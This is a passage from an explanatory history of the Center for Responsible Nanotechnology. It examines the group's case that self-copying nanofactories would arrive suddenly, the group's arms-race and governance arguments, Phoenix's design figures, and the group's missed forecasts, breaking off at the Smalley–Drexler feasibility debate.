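# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and arms races over nanofactories

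## What a nanofactory is, and who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Chris Phoenix, a software engineer, and Mike Treder, a business manager, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small policy group in the United States, in December 2002. CRN focused on molecular manufacturing, which means building products under computer control by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions. This was not possible on a useful scale then and still isn't. Phoenix and Treder expected that within a decade or two it would be done by nanofactories, self-contained machines, perhaps small enough for a kitchen counter, that could make large products and copies of themselves. For about six years they tried to persuade governments and the public that nanofactories would arrive abruptly, set off a dangerous arms race and need shared international control.

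### From loose assemblers to a factory in a box

Histories of the idea usually begin with *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959. Feynman found nothing in the laws of physics against arranging matter atom by atom, and he imagined machine tools that make smaller machine tools, which make still smaller ones, but he offered no design. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the first popular description of the machinery in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its central device was the assembler, a robot arm of molecular size that would bond reactive molecules onto a workpiece in a programmed order. Assemblers could build more assemblers, and Drexler imagined enormous numbers of them building a rocket engine in a vat of fluid. The same idea led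 to public fear of "grey goo", escaped replicators that feed on living matter and multiply without limit.

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical text full of calculations about friction, heat and error rates, mostly replaces the swarm with a factory. Tiny devices called fabricators are fixed in place, and each repeats a few operations and passes on what it makes. CRN's founders adopted this later picture.

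The work starts with mechanosynthesis, in which a tool tip carries a small reactive molecule to a chosen spot on the workpiece, presses it into place and withdraws, leaving one or a few atoms bonded there. The founders mainly had diamond or a similar material in mind, because a stiff, densely bonded solid comes out with an exact and predictable shape. After many of these placements, a fabricator has made a block perhaps 0.2 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), which is too small to be useful by itself. Convergent assembly joins small blocks into larger ones in stages until the product is full-sized. If each stage joins eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, n stages increase the width by a factor of 2^n, so nineteen stages turn 0.2-micron blocks into a product about ten centimetres wide. That product contains 8^19 of the original blocks, or roughly 10^17, so the scheme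 needs vast numbers of fabricators working in parallel.

Phoenix published a nanofactory design in 2003 but later changed his mind about part of it. In an essay that Treder circulated in the *Responsible Nanotechnology Newsletter* (2006), Phoenix credited John Burch and Drexler with a simpler arrangement, planar assembly, in which the machine attaches tiny blocks directly to the growing product and never handles a large part. Phoenix thought such a factory could probably cover many square centimetres with no moving part bigger than a micron.

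In *Revolution in a Box* (2006), an interview with the futurist Jamais Cascio, the founders said that intricate laboratory work would produce the first nanofactory, a minute one, which would build a bigger one, and so on many times over. They expected an early usable model to make laptops, phones, household appliances and cars. They thought food would come late, partly because loose water molecules would clog the machinery.

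Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, observed that most of the threatening scenarios involved tiny manufacturing systems that run amok or that people use to make destructive products. They proposed a relatively large, self-contained machine under central control instead. Fabricators inside it are fixed to their neighbours and depend on outside power and feedstock, so they cannot move away and gather their own materials. This largely removes the risk of grey goo. Enclosure alone would not stop an owner from making weapons, which is why the proposal includes central control.

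### The nanotechnology that governments were paying for

Most laboratories used the word "nanotechnology" for work that had very little to do with nanofactories. Programmes such as the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American federal effort, mostly paid for research on materials and devices with features between about 1 and 100 nanometres, such as fine powders, coatings, carbon nanotubes and smaller electronic parts. None of these is a machine for making other things. *The Big Downturn?*, a critical study by the ETC Group, a technology watchdog, put worldwide government spending on nanotechnology at more than $50 billion through 2009.

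The safety questions about nanomaterials were also different. They concerned whether very small particles harm lungs, cells or rivers, and institutions had begun to fund research on them. The US initiative planned $38.5 million of environmental, health and safety research for fiscal 2006, according to the National Academies. In April 2005 the Pew Charitable Trusts (2005) announced a two-year, $3 million project on possible health and environmental effects, at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington. Even the phrase "responsible development" had an official sense that mostly concerned materials. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, by McCray, Mody and colleagues (2016), for example, comes from a federally funded centre whose directors described their purpose as the responsible development of "sophisticated materials and technologies" important to the nation's economy.

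In a February 2003 press release, *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) distinguished "structural" from "molecular" nanotechnology and insisted that each needed its own analysis and administration. CRN's founders had a practical reason to keep the two apart, since a toxicity test on a powder has no bearing on an arms race, and a regulator who thinks of nanotechnology as powder will not look for one.

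### Two founders and no salaries

A profile and interview by the news site Nanotechnology Now (2001) traces Phoenix's interest in the subject to Drexler's course at Stanford in 1988. Phoenix took a master's degree in computer science there in 1991, wrote embedded software for six years and then moved into dyslexia correction. He told the site that grey goo was quite unlikely. He ranked underuse of the technology as the greatest danger, because he believed it could save most of the fifty million people who die each year.

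Treder's background was in managing technology and communications companies. He was also an early organiser in transhumanism, the movement for using technology to extend human abilities. James Hughes (2011) wrote in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012* that Treder was one of the people who had recruited him to the movement in 2001. By these accounts, neither founder had worked as a chemist or in arms control, the two fields their argument would rely on most.

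The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) announced its founding in January 2003. It was based in New York, with Treder as president and Phoenix as director of research. Phoenix called their role "primarily educational", but by June the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) was saying that it warned against leaving molecular nanotechnology unregulated and wanted countries to coordinate its development. In *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003), a reporter for the trade publication Semiconductor Digest contrasted the pair with novelists and activists who fired off warnings, and credited them with preferring dispassionate data.

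CRN paid no salaries. It was an affiliate of World Care, a charity that handled its donations, and was funded largely by individual gifts and small grants. In October 2005 the National Science Foundation awarded $6.2 million to a new Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, according to *Scientists to assess societal implications of nanotechnology* (2005). The academics there knew the older visions of nanotechnology well. David Guston, its director, wrote about Feynman's talk and *Engines of Creation*, but placed them in a realm where scientists had "allowed their minds to take flight". The Foresight Institute reprinted the passage in *CNS director on choosing a nanotech future*.

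CRN lacked staff, so it recruited outside experts to a Task Force. *New Task Force to Study Nanotech Implications* (Treder, 2005) named the charter members on 16 August 2005, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the writer David Brin, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures-research network. The Society of Manufacturing Engineers and the Society of Police Futurists International joined as organisations. By February 2006 the founders counted more than 60 participants, who were to produce policy recommendations and began by writing essays on their worst fears. Cascio belonged to the Task Force when he interviewed the founders, and he later became CRN's director of impacts analysis, so his published interview presents their views clearly but contains few hard questions.

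CRN's end has no single date. Its column on Nanotechnology Now began in February 2007 and ran to eighteen pieces. Phoenix wrote his last in September 2007, and Treder wrote the final piece, *Center for Responsible Nanotechnology* (2008), dated 21 November 2008. A week earlier CRN was due to hold a joint seminar on global catastrophic risks in California, according to a newsletter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2008). A guest author was still posting on CRN's weblog just before Christmas. Treder left around the end of 2008, judging from two later sources. Hughes wrote in December 2011 that Treder had been managing director of the IEET for three years, and a biography in the IEET's *Opening Remarks* (2010) gives him six years as CRN's executive director. Afterwards CRN's name appeared mainly in biographies. The IEET still listed Cascio's CRN post in December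 2009, and in February 2010 Treder had a seat on CRN's board of advisers.

### Between relinquishment and laissez-faire

When CRN began, the best-known proposal for dealing with the dangers of nanotechnology was to stop developing it. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had proposed this in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, which governments could watch, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require mainly knowledge. He warned that small groups could therefore misuse these technologies, and that their products might copy themselves. He doubted that defences could keep up, and thought the realistic course was relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit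 of the knowledge behind them. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and wanted verification and a scientists' code of conduct to support any new renunciation.

CRN argued that a ban would fail. Treder (2003) gave several reasons in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*. Nuclear non-proliferation had been a partial success, but many nations had still obtained a nuclear capability. Biologists, chemists and electronics firms were developing the underlying techniques for legitimate purposes and would continue to do so. No nation would risk letting another develop the technology first. The promised benefits, from cheap goods to medicine, would make a ban harder to enact and enforce. When the ETC Group called in early 2003 for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials, CRN's founders added that a global shutdown of molecular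 work would drive research underground and could create a black market.

This answers Joy's argument about enforcement but little else in his case. Some people would evade a permanent ban, which is a reason not to rely on one, but that does not show that developing the technology quickly is safer than developing it slowly. Treder granted in the same paper that the world might be able to delay it. CRN wanted development "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly", which leaves the speed entirely to whoever judges what is safe.

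To defend going ahead at all, Treder had to address the precautionary principle, the rule in environmental policy for acting under scientific uncertainty. A law review article by Lin-Easton (2001) had already assessed molecular nanotechnology against it. Treder split the principle into two forms. The strict form requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk. He rejected it because almost any research carries some risk, so the rule would stop nearly all science, and because it leaves out the risks of doing nothing. He listed three such risks, and repeated them in *CRN Analysis Of The Precautionary Principle, As Applied To MNT* (2003): the world might find no other solution to certain pressing problems, less responsible people might develop the technology in place of responsible ones, and ignorance would leave everyone badly prepared for misuse.

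Under the active form of the precautionary principle, people should look for less risky alternatives and take responsibility for potential risks. Treder modelled this on Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. From this he concluded that the right course was "the least risky plan that is realistically feasible", and that the safest option appeared to be a single global development programme, with wide but restricted use of the resulting machines.

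Treder's conclusion does not follow from the Rio declaration alone. The declaration permits protective measures but gives no reason to develop a hazardous technology, so Treder has to add the premise that somebody will develop it regardless. His reading is sensible if that premise is true, but if molecular manufacturing is impossible or a century away, two of his three risks of inaction almost disappear, and there is no longer a case for hurrying.

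The founders gave Cascio a five-part account of what they meant by "responsible", which Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, repeated almost word for word:

- take effective precautions to forestall a new arms race;
- keep any single country, bloc of countries or multinational company from monopolising the technology;
- share the benefits as widely as possible, so that no "nano-divide" opens;
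- recognise that the environmental effects could be good or bad, and adopt sensible global regulations;
- guard against severe economic disruption, social chaos and the suffering they would cause.

The call for a single programme and the ban on monopoly together leave little choice but an international programme, because it cannot belong to any one nation, bloc or company.

CRN opposed leaving nanofactories to the market as well as banning them. In *CRN at Five Years Old*, a review of CRN's record, Treder (2008) called laissez-faire "very dicey" because he thought the dangers were too great for unregulated distribution. He was less sure of this than of the case against a ban. He conceded that there were good arguments for preferring solutions that emerge from networks of people to ones that an authority imposes from above, and that CRN might be wrong.

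The founders' case for public action began with the claim that nanofactories would arrive suddenly, because each one could build more. A country that held them alone could outarm everybody else, so rivals would race for them. They argued that this race would be less stable than the nuclear one, with accelerating build-ups and a temptation to strike first. Since neither an open market nor a lone government could safely manage such machines, an international administration would have to exist before the first of them worked. Each step in this argument depends on the one before. If the technology developed over decades, rivals would have time to watch each other and bargain, and a stable race would be a weak argument for a world authority. Treder recognized how much depended on the timing, and wrote in 2008 that unless CRN could establish urgency, its other positions might be "only of academic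 interest".

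## Why CRN expected nanofactories to arrive suddenly

CRN's case for urgency rested on two separate claims. The first was that a working nanofactory and its copies could multiply into millions within weeks. The second was that outsiders would see little that looked like a nanofactory until a fully capable one was running. If only the first were true, governments would have years to prepare for a hectic few months, whereas the second alone would surprise them but leave time to respond. Phoenix believed both, and he told Rawstern (2003) in the Nanotechnology Now interview *All About Bootstrapping* that "there won't be time for reactive policy-making". Most of his evidence came from an engineering study he had published a month earlier.

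### The 2003 design

In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) asked how much work would remain once somebody had built a single fabricator. He assumed a fabricator about 200 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) that could turn simple dissolved molecules into objects as complicated as itself. He modelled it on an "assembler" that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had worked out on paper in 1999. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) placed the resulting factory in a line of earlier schemes by Drexler and Merkle. Phoenix added about 80 pages of detail on power, cooling, control, spare parts and layout for a complete tabletop machine.

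Each fabricator makes one block of its own size per working cycle, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. The basic unit of the factory is a production module, a box about 16 microns across with a computer on one side and two facing walls of 81 by 81 fabricators. The module uses only 4,096 fabricators on each wall at a time and keeps the rest as spares, because background radiation will steadily destroy some fabricators. Phoenix borrowed Drexler's estimate that a cubic micron of delicate machinery has up to a 3% chance of damage in a year. For one fabricator the chance is about one in 4,000, but a factory with 10^17 fabricators and no spares would break almost at once. He therefore gave each of the first four joining stages nine inputs, though each needs only eight, and calculated that this would make the factory very reliable.

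Small cranes inside the module carry out the first four stages of convergent assembly, and the other fifteen take place outside it. The finished cube is 10.5 centimetres wide and weighs about 4 kilograms if solid diamond. The factory measures 94 by 92 by 41 centimetres, but it is mostly working space and coolant channels, so Phoenix put its mass at only 9.4 kilograms, 7 of which are fabricators and computers.

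Joining the blocks takes very little time in this scheme, so a cycle lasts roughly as long as one fabricator needs to make one block. Phoenix had little evidence for this time and used three hours, which he called "plausible, though not defensible". Merkle had calculated 28 hours for a billion atoms, but his assembler received its instructions as pressure pulses through a fluid, and he thought its internal parts could run ten times faster. Drexler had assumed one hour for a more advanced factory. Merkle also told Phoenix that a much higher speed "should work if you're careful", which would have meant about fifteen minutes.

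A factory weighs somewhat more than twice what it can make in a cycle, so it needs two or three cycles to produce its own mass. Phoenix added another cycle to replace blocks damaged by radiation. A copy would therefore take three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours (fifteen in his overview), and a factory twice as big would take five or six cycles.

For energy he allowed 10,000 zeptojoules, or 10^-17 joules, for every atom placed. That was more than the sum of his separate guesses for friction, chemistry and computing. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so

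5 × 10^25 atoms × 10^-17 joules = 5 × 10^8 joules, or about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

Cooling would bring the total to under 250 kilowatt-hours, which cost less than $20 at the time. At full speed, the factory would draw about 200 kilowatts excluding cooling, as much as a small workshop full of heavy machines. Removing the heat would take nearly two litres of icy slurry per second.

### A billion factories in thirty doublings

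If every nanofactory builds a copy of itself, and each copy immediately starts building another, the number of factories doubles with each round of copying. Thirty doublings turn one factory into 2^30, or 1,073,741,824. Treder and Phoenix used this example in a 2007 book chapter, summarised in *Molecular Manufacturing*, an article in a Dartmouth College student journal. They wrote that with one doubling a day, a month would produce enough nanofactories for every household in the world. With one doubling an hour, it would take thirty hours. Phoenix's own figure of nine to twelve hours per copy gives a billion factories in eleven to fifteen days.

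Nearly all of the speed comes from copies making more copies. In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, CRN's announcement of the 2003 paper, Treder claimed that each tabletop factory "could make ten thousand more pretty quickly". At Phoenix's speed, a single factory would need more than ten years to make that many by itself. If its copies also made copies, fourteen doublings would be enough, and they would take about a week. An owner who used the copies to make other products, or could not supply them with enough material and power, would not get close to exponential growth.

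By Phoenix's own figures, power would soon become a problem. He calculated that a large, one-gigawatt power station could supply enough electricity to build about 12,000 factories a day, at 8 kilograms each and 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The table below applies the same mass and energy figures to a population that starts with one factory and doubles every day.

| Day | Factories in existence | Average power to build that day's copies | Mass of that day's copies |
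|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.04 gigawatts | 4 tonnes |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.4 gigawatts | 130 tonnes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 44 gigawatts | 4,200 tonnes |
| 25 | about 34 million | 1,400 gigawatts | 134,000 tonnes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 45,000 gigawatts | 4.3 million tonnes |

On day 15 the copies would need more power than a large power station produces. On day 26 they would need more electricity than the world generated in 2003, which averaged a little under 2,000 gigawatts. Faster copying would only reach the limit sooner. With one doubling an hour, a gigawatt would no longer be enough after about ten hours, when there would be only a thousand factories. More efficient machines would not help much. Phoenix thought that special-purpose mills could cut energy use by orders of magnitude, but each tenfold saving allows only a little over three more doublings.

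Once power runs short, growth is no longer exponential and is limited by the electricity supply. A single power station dedicated to nanofactories would take about 245 years to make a billion of them at 12,000 a day. A thousand stations, about half of the world's supply at the time, would take three months. Phoenix wrote in 2003 that "a few months" might be enough to supply the world's population if feedstock was easy to produce, and his figures roughly support this if a thousand gigawatts are available.

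He expected the factories to build their own power supply. He estimated that about four square miles of desert collectors would match the output of a one-gigawatt power station, and that a lightweight collector would take only a few days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If so, the energy supply could also grow exponentially, although more slowly than the factories. At one doubling a week, for instance, thirty doublings would take about seven months. The original one-month schedule would be much harder to keep, since its last day would require about 180,000 square miles of collectors, more than the area of California. People would also have to acquire the land, carry the collectors there and connect them, and faster copying would not speed up that work.

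Copying a factory at home would take longer still. Phoenix suggested that a household could run its factory at reduced speed to limit the heat. A household that could spare ten kilowatts day and night would need more than eight days for each copy.

Feedstock is harder to judge, because nobody knew what the fabricator would consume. It would mostly be carbon and hydrogen, which are plentiful, and a billion factories contain less than nine million tonnes of material. But the fabricator might need these elements in the form of ultrapure complex chemicals, which Phoenix noted can cost thousands of dollars per gram. At $1,000 per gram, the material for one 8-kilogram factory costs $8 million, while the electricity costs at most $160. He had two reasons to expect a much lower price. The fabricator has to grip each molecule by its shape, so it would reject most impurities itself, and nanofactories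 could build compact chemical plants to make their own feedstock. But he put off the estimate until somebody had designed a fabricator, and his figure of 12,000 factories a day did not include the energy for making feedstock.

In September 2004 a blogger who signed as selenite0 pointed to the same weakness. The blogger thought the basic design would work but denied that it could copy itself at anything like the stated speed. A new factory is useless without a power plant and a cooling unit, so the system has to copy those as well, and making the nanofactory itself might be a small fraction of the job. Phoenix agreed in the comments that anyone building thousands of nanofactories would need a new source of power. He admitted that he had not calculated the mass of the cooling plant, though he expected a thin one to be enough. The blogger's argument was stronger, because a doubling time has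 to cover everything a factory needs in order to run, and Phoenix's nine to twelve hours covers only the nanofactory itself.

Fast spread to every household is implausible on CRN's own numbers, but governments would still have reason to worry about each other. A state that could spare a single power station could have tens of thousands of nanofactories within three weeks of the first one. The same station could then run enough of them to make nearly a hundred tonnes of products a day.

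### From a speck to a tabletop in forty days

CRN's argument for short warning starts with the first machine, which would be so small that reaching a tabletop model would take a series of progressively larger machines. Phoenix called this process bootstrapping. A machine large enough to make anything a person could hold would already have copied or enlarged itself dozens of times, so the first useful model would have to be fast.

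His schedule has about sixty steps, most of which double the production capacity. The first twelve take two cycles each and produce 4,096 fabricators. Three more cycles produce a complete production module. After that, 44 doublings of at least five cycles each lead to the full-sized factory:

12 × 2 + 3 + 44 × 5 = 247 cycles.

Phoenix rounded this up to between 250 and 300 cycles and, at three hours each, estimated a minimum of about 40 days. Ten doublings, or about a week, before the tabletop model is ready, the largest factory in the world weighs nine grams. A week before that, it weighs a few milligrams. An intelligence agency looking for large buildings or unusual purchases would therefore find almost nothing.

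There is also a physical reason not to expect a long period of slow, half-useful machines. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, a paper first prepared for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, Phoenix (2005) asked how long a tool needs to process its own weight in material. If a tool becomes ten times smaller in each dimension, its mass falls by a factor of 1,000 and it can move about ten times faster. Its output relative to its mass therefore rises by a factor of about 10,000, the fourth power of the change in size.

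A scanning probe microscope, which can detect and move single atoms with a fine tip, weighs perhaps two kilograms. If it places ten carbon atoms a second, it needs about 10^25 seconds to build its own mass, far longer than the age of the universe. The same tool shrunk a million times, to 100 nanometres, would need about ten seconds. (Phoenix's paper gives times ten times as long in both cases, which seems to be a mistake but does not affect the argument.) Phoenix wrote that even 10,000 seconds would make a very worthwhile manufacturing technology. An inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink.

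This is a good argument about machines that already work, but it is much less useful for estimating how long people would need to get them working. Phoenix acknowledged that his 40-day figure depends on every design in the series working at the first attempt. For a real project, he gave Rawstern an estimate of about three months between the first fabricator and the nanofactory, which leaves around seven weeks for fixing problems. He thought this was reasonable because most of the steps repeat one layout at a larger size, and because engineers could design and simulate the whole series beforehand. Selenite0 answered that simulations of a new technology miss its "unknown unknowns", and expected trouble from impure feedstock, stray reactive molecules and broken fragments inside the machine. If each of the sixty devices needed one month of redesign, bootstrapping would take five years.

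The period of short warning would also begin only once the first fabricator existed. Treder granted in his announcement that designing and building one would need significant research, and Phoenix told Rawstern that even a crash programme would take four or five years. Rivals might notice such a programme, or the publications that came before it. In the 2005 paper, Phoenix described three milestones along the way. In the first, basic molecular manufacturing, machines build precise molecules under digital control, which might yield sensors and research tools. In the second, the exponential stage, they build more machines like themselves and can produce computers or medicines in quantity. In the third, the integrated stage, they combine their output into large products. He called the process potentially "incremental", and each milestone would become public if its owners wanted to sell anything.

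He replied to selenite0 that early products would mislead people. They would get used to the current rate of change and assume that nothing could go faster, and then the last small step to full automation would cut the cost of each manufactured feature at least a thousandfold. He added that even a year was not enough time to make policy. Selenite0 thought this last step would be an anticlimax. The first machine to copy itself would do so slowly and make worse goods than specialised factories, so it would be "an existence proof, not a transformative device". Phoenix's scaling argument gives a reason to doubt that the machine alone would be slow, but it has no bearing on the quality of the goods.

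Later events suggest that the slow part of development comes before the first fabricator. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort to build a diamond-based nanofactory, the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to one came only in 2025.

### Cheaper tools and a second project

CRN also expected a surprise because it thought the project would get cheaper every year even if nobody worked on it, since other industries were paying for the tools it needed. The 2005 paper lists faster computers for simulating molecules, probe microscopes with two tips that can touch each other, electron microscopes that deposit tiny structures, ion beams that cut with near-atomic accuracy, and new stiff polymers whose shape chemists can plan. Phoenix told Rawstern that a programme begun in 2003 would cost billions of dollars and need outstanding leadership, since nobody knew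 which approach would work. He said one begun in 2010 could finish in three years for well under a billion, which "even corporations could fund".

If that is right, the number of organisations able to try grows each year, and a government that watches only the richest states will eventually miss one. A follow-up study supported the same view. Bradbury's *Moving closer to "real" molecular manufacturing* reported CRN's announcement that Phoenix, under a grant from NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, had described two ways to build the initial tools with existing technology and judged development "relatively straightforward".

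A team that starts second also has the advantage of knowing that a nanofactory can be built. It can skip the approaches that failed, buy better instruments and perhaps hire people from the first team. CRN argued that because costs were falling, somebody would build a nanofactory almost as soon as it became possible. But falling costs also shorten the leader's head start, which makes a monopoly harder to keep.

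### Designs waiting for a machine

A billion nanofactories would change little if nobody had designed anything for them to make. Ted Kaehler argued in 1996 that engineers would have to test every new product and technique, and that this would prevent a sudden disruption. Phoenix thought cheap prototypes would remove most of the delay.

He argued that if a nanofactory can deliver a prototype within a day, designers of physical products will work by trial and error, and he compared two kinds of computer chip to explain why. A custom chip can take months and thousands of dollars to manufacture and may be useless if it contains a mistake, so its designers often spend months simulating it first. A field-programmable gate array is a general-purpose chip that loads its design from a file each time someone switches it on. Its designers can change the design in seconds, so many of them skip formal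 simulation, try the design, find the fault and try again.

Reusable parts would also reduce the design work. Nobody can specify every block in a product individually, so Phoenix wanted specialists to prepare a small library of tested blocks, some solid, some full of motors or computer logic. Product designers would fill whole regions with repeating patterns of these blocks, much as programmers use standard code libraries. He thought a full description of the nanofactory itself might fit into about 100 gigabytes. Much of this work could be done before the first fabricator existed, and if it were, a catalogue of designs would be ready when the factory was.

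Phoenix acknowledged that products as complex as modern software would probably have as many bugs, and that it might be extremely hard to inspect the inside of a faulty one. In Kaehler's defense, I think the bigger problem is that testing a prototype often takes much longer than building it. A new aircraft has to fly for many hours, and an implant has to stay in a body for years. Fast prototyping would best suit computers, sensors, simple household goods, and any weapons whose makers were willing to skip safety trials.

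### Hanson's conditions for a sudden advantage

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treated suddenness as something that depends on circumstances. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, a short paper on which Phoenix was one of the people who gave comments, took no side on whether the technology was feasible. It describes five situations, each of which adds an assumption to the one before:

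1. Atomic precision: manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them, which allows better computers and sensors and perhaps tiny medical implants.
2. General plants: factories that make many kinds of goods from a few inputs displace most specialised factories, as general-purpose computers displaced most specialised signal processors.
3. Local production: small, almost fully automatic plants in or near people's homes do most of the manufacturing.
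4. Over-capacity: these plants are so cheap and fast that they usually stand idle, as home computers do.
5. Self-reproduction: a plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

Hanson considered the milder situations more likely but the radical ones more consequential. A large and sudden advantage appears only with self-reproduction, and it goes to whichever company or military power achieves that first. The size of the advantage depends on how expensive production was just before. Its suddenness depends on the copying time, the leader's head start and whether designs that exploit the lower cost are ready.

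CRN mostly compared the nanofactory with the factories of 2003, so it assumed that manufacturing would still be expensive when nanofactories arrived. If the world first passes through Hanson's third and fourth situations, people will already have cheap local plants standing idle, and a plant that can copy itself will be much less of a shock. The kind of product also matters. Phoenix told Rawstern that nanofactories could make everything "from a wristwatch to a wastebasket to a washing machine". At up to $20 of electricity per kilogram, a nanofactory-made wastebasket would be hard to sell for less than an ordinary plastic one, even if it weighed a tenth as much. Phoenix's claim that nanofactory output would be competitive at almost any price is more plausible for computers, aerospace parts and military hardware, which can cost thousands of dollars per kilogram.

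Copying time is CRN's strongest point under Hanson's test. Even if Phoenix underestimated it by a factor of 100, a copy would take five to seven weeks, still much less than a year. Thirty doublings would then take three or four years, which is fast for an industry but leaves time for legislation and for rivals to catch up.

At Phoenix's speed, a leader with the whole electricity supply of the United States would be using all of it within two weeks, and from then on its stock of factories would grow only as fast as its power supply. A rival who arrives a month later can go through the same two weeks of growth. A month's lead is therefore valuable mainly for what the leader does during that month. The gap does not automatically keep widening, as it would if the factories could keep doubling without a power limit.

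CRN could argue that the library of blocks and work done in advance would speed up product design. Hanson expected home plants to attract hobbyist designers, as personal computers attracted hobbyist programmers. But he also observed that once plants are cheap and idle, most of a product's cost lies in design, marketing and regulation. A factory's ability to copy itself overnight does not speed up any of these.

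Michael Vassar's essay *Corporate Cornucopia*, from CRN's own Task Force, forecast a more gradual course if a company developed the technology. A company would have reason to limit the spread of nanofactories. If it sold ones that could copy themselves, each customer could supply the next for little more than the price of feedstock and electricity, so the company would do better to sell finished products, or machines designed not to make other machines. Phoenix had expected in 2003 that design costs and licence fees might make up most of the price of nanofactory goods, which already assumed an owner who controlled access. Under such an owner, the number of factories would depend on the sales plan and hardly at all on how fast they could be copied.

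Phoenix would probably have replied by pointing to leaks. He told Rawstern that nanofactories would be very easy to smuggle, since a single smuggled one could build as many more as black-market buyers wanted. A company could keep the pace slow only while no machine that left its premises could copy itself and no competitor would sell one that could.

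## CRN's dates and the dispute over feasibility

All of this would matter only once somebody built a fabricator. Between 2001 and 2008, Phoenix and Treder published at least seven forecasts of when that would happen. Most of the dates have now passed, and nobody has built a nanofactory.

### Seven forecasts

Phoenix was making forecasts a year before CRN existed. In Nanotechnology Now's *Chris Phoenix* (2001), a December interview, he said his estimate had moved from 2010 to about 2008. He expected the first self-copying assembler in six to ten years and a tabletop factory a few months later.

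Seven months later, Phoenix (2002) was more careful in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*. He wrote that nobody could give a sensible timeline, because the date depended more on politics than on technology. A government that spent a few billion dollars and employed 10,000 researchers might succeed in five to eight years. A company would have to wait perhaps ten years for better tools and five more for a convincing business case, though he admitted that the number was a guess. Even if nobody tried, other industries would make the job so easy that in thirty years an assembler "might make a good PhD thesis". These cases roughly match his closing forecast that an assembler would arrive possibly within ten years, likely within fifteen and almost certainly within thirty.

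Most of the conditions soon disappeared from CRN's forecasts. In *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* (August 2003), Phoenix had "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. In *A Time to Prepare* (2005), Treder gave much earlier dates with one condition, "assuming the theory works". He repeated two of them in *Predicting the Future* (2006) and thought CRN had "solid grounds" for them. He was more cautious in a December 2007 press release, which ScienceBlog ran as *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*. He called a fifteen-year time frame "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous", and CRN added that some experts thought 2020 possible. Two months later he published revised dates.

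| Forecast made | By | Possible | Likely | Almost certain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Phoenix | – | 2007–2011 | – | Missed |
| July 2002 | Phoenix | before 2012 | 2017 | 2032 | "Likely" date missed, 2032 still open |
| August 2003 | Phoenix | 2013 | – | 2033 | 2033 still open |
| January 2005 | Treder | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | Missed |
| November 2006 | Treder | – | 2015 | 2020 | Missed |
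| December 2007 | Treder | 2020–2022 | – | – | Passed |
| February 2008 | Treder | 2010–2015 | 2015–2020 | 2020–2025 | Missed |

A forecast that something "might" happen can hardly be wrong, so the other two columns matter more. Every "likely" date has passed, as has every date Treder called almost certain. Only Phoenix's outer limits of 2032 and 2033 are still in the future.

Treder's near-certain date of 2020 was twelve years earlier than Phoenix's, and it is hard to see why. The only technical finding he cited in the 2005 essay was that a self-copying system might be simpler to design than a desktop computer's processor. That might shorten the later stages of a project, but it gives no reason to expect the first working fabricator sooner. The near-certain date was fifteen years away in January 2005 and still twelve to seventeen years away in February 2008.

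Treder believed that other scientists were moving towards his view. He wrote in 2008 that mainstream opinion had gone from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and that the gap was steadily shrinking. He had some grounds for this, since Mihail Roco, an architect of the American nanotechnology programme, had written in 2006 that the field would expand to include "molecular nanosystems" after 2015–2020, in a passage reprinted in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* But Roco meant networks of molecules that act as devices, which are much less ambitious than a factory that copies itself. When Treder toured Australia, William Price, a professor of nanotechnology in Sydney, said desktop factories might be possible but did not expect them within fifteen years, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology desktop factories timing debated*.

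James von Ehr, head of the company Zyvex, shared CRN's optimism. Freitas and Merkle cite Treder's account of a March 2004 conference at which von Ehr announced a ten-year plan to build an assembler. Phoenix had considered Zyvex the closest to building one.

### Smalley and the very short list

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University and a Nobel laureate for the discovery of fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought such machines would never appear. He said so in the subtitle of his September 2001 article in *Scientific American*, which the Foresight Institute gives in a list of references. He and Drexler debated whether the machines were feasible in four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

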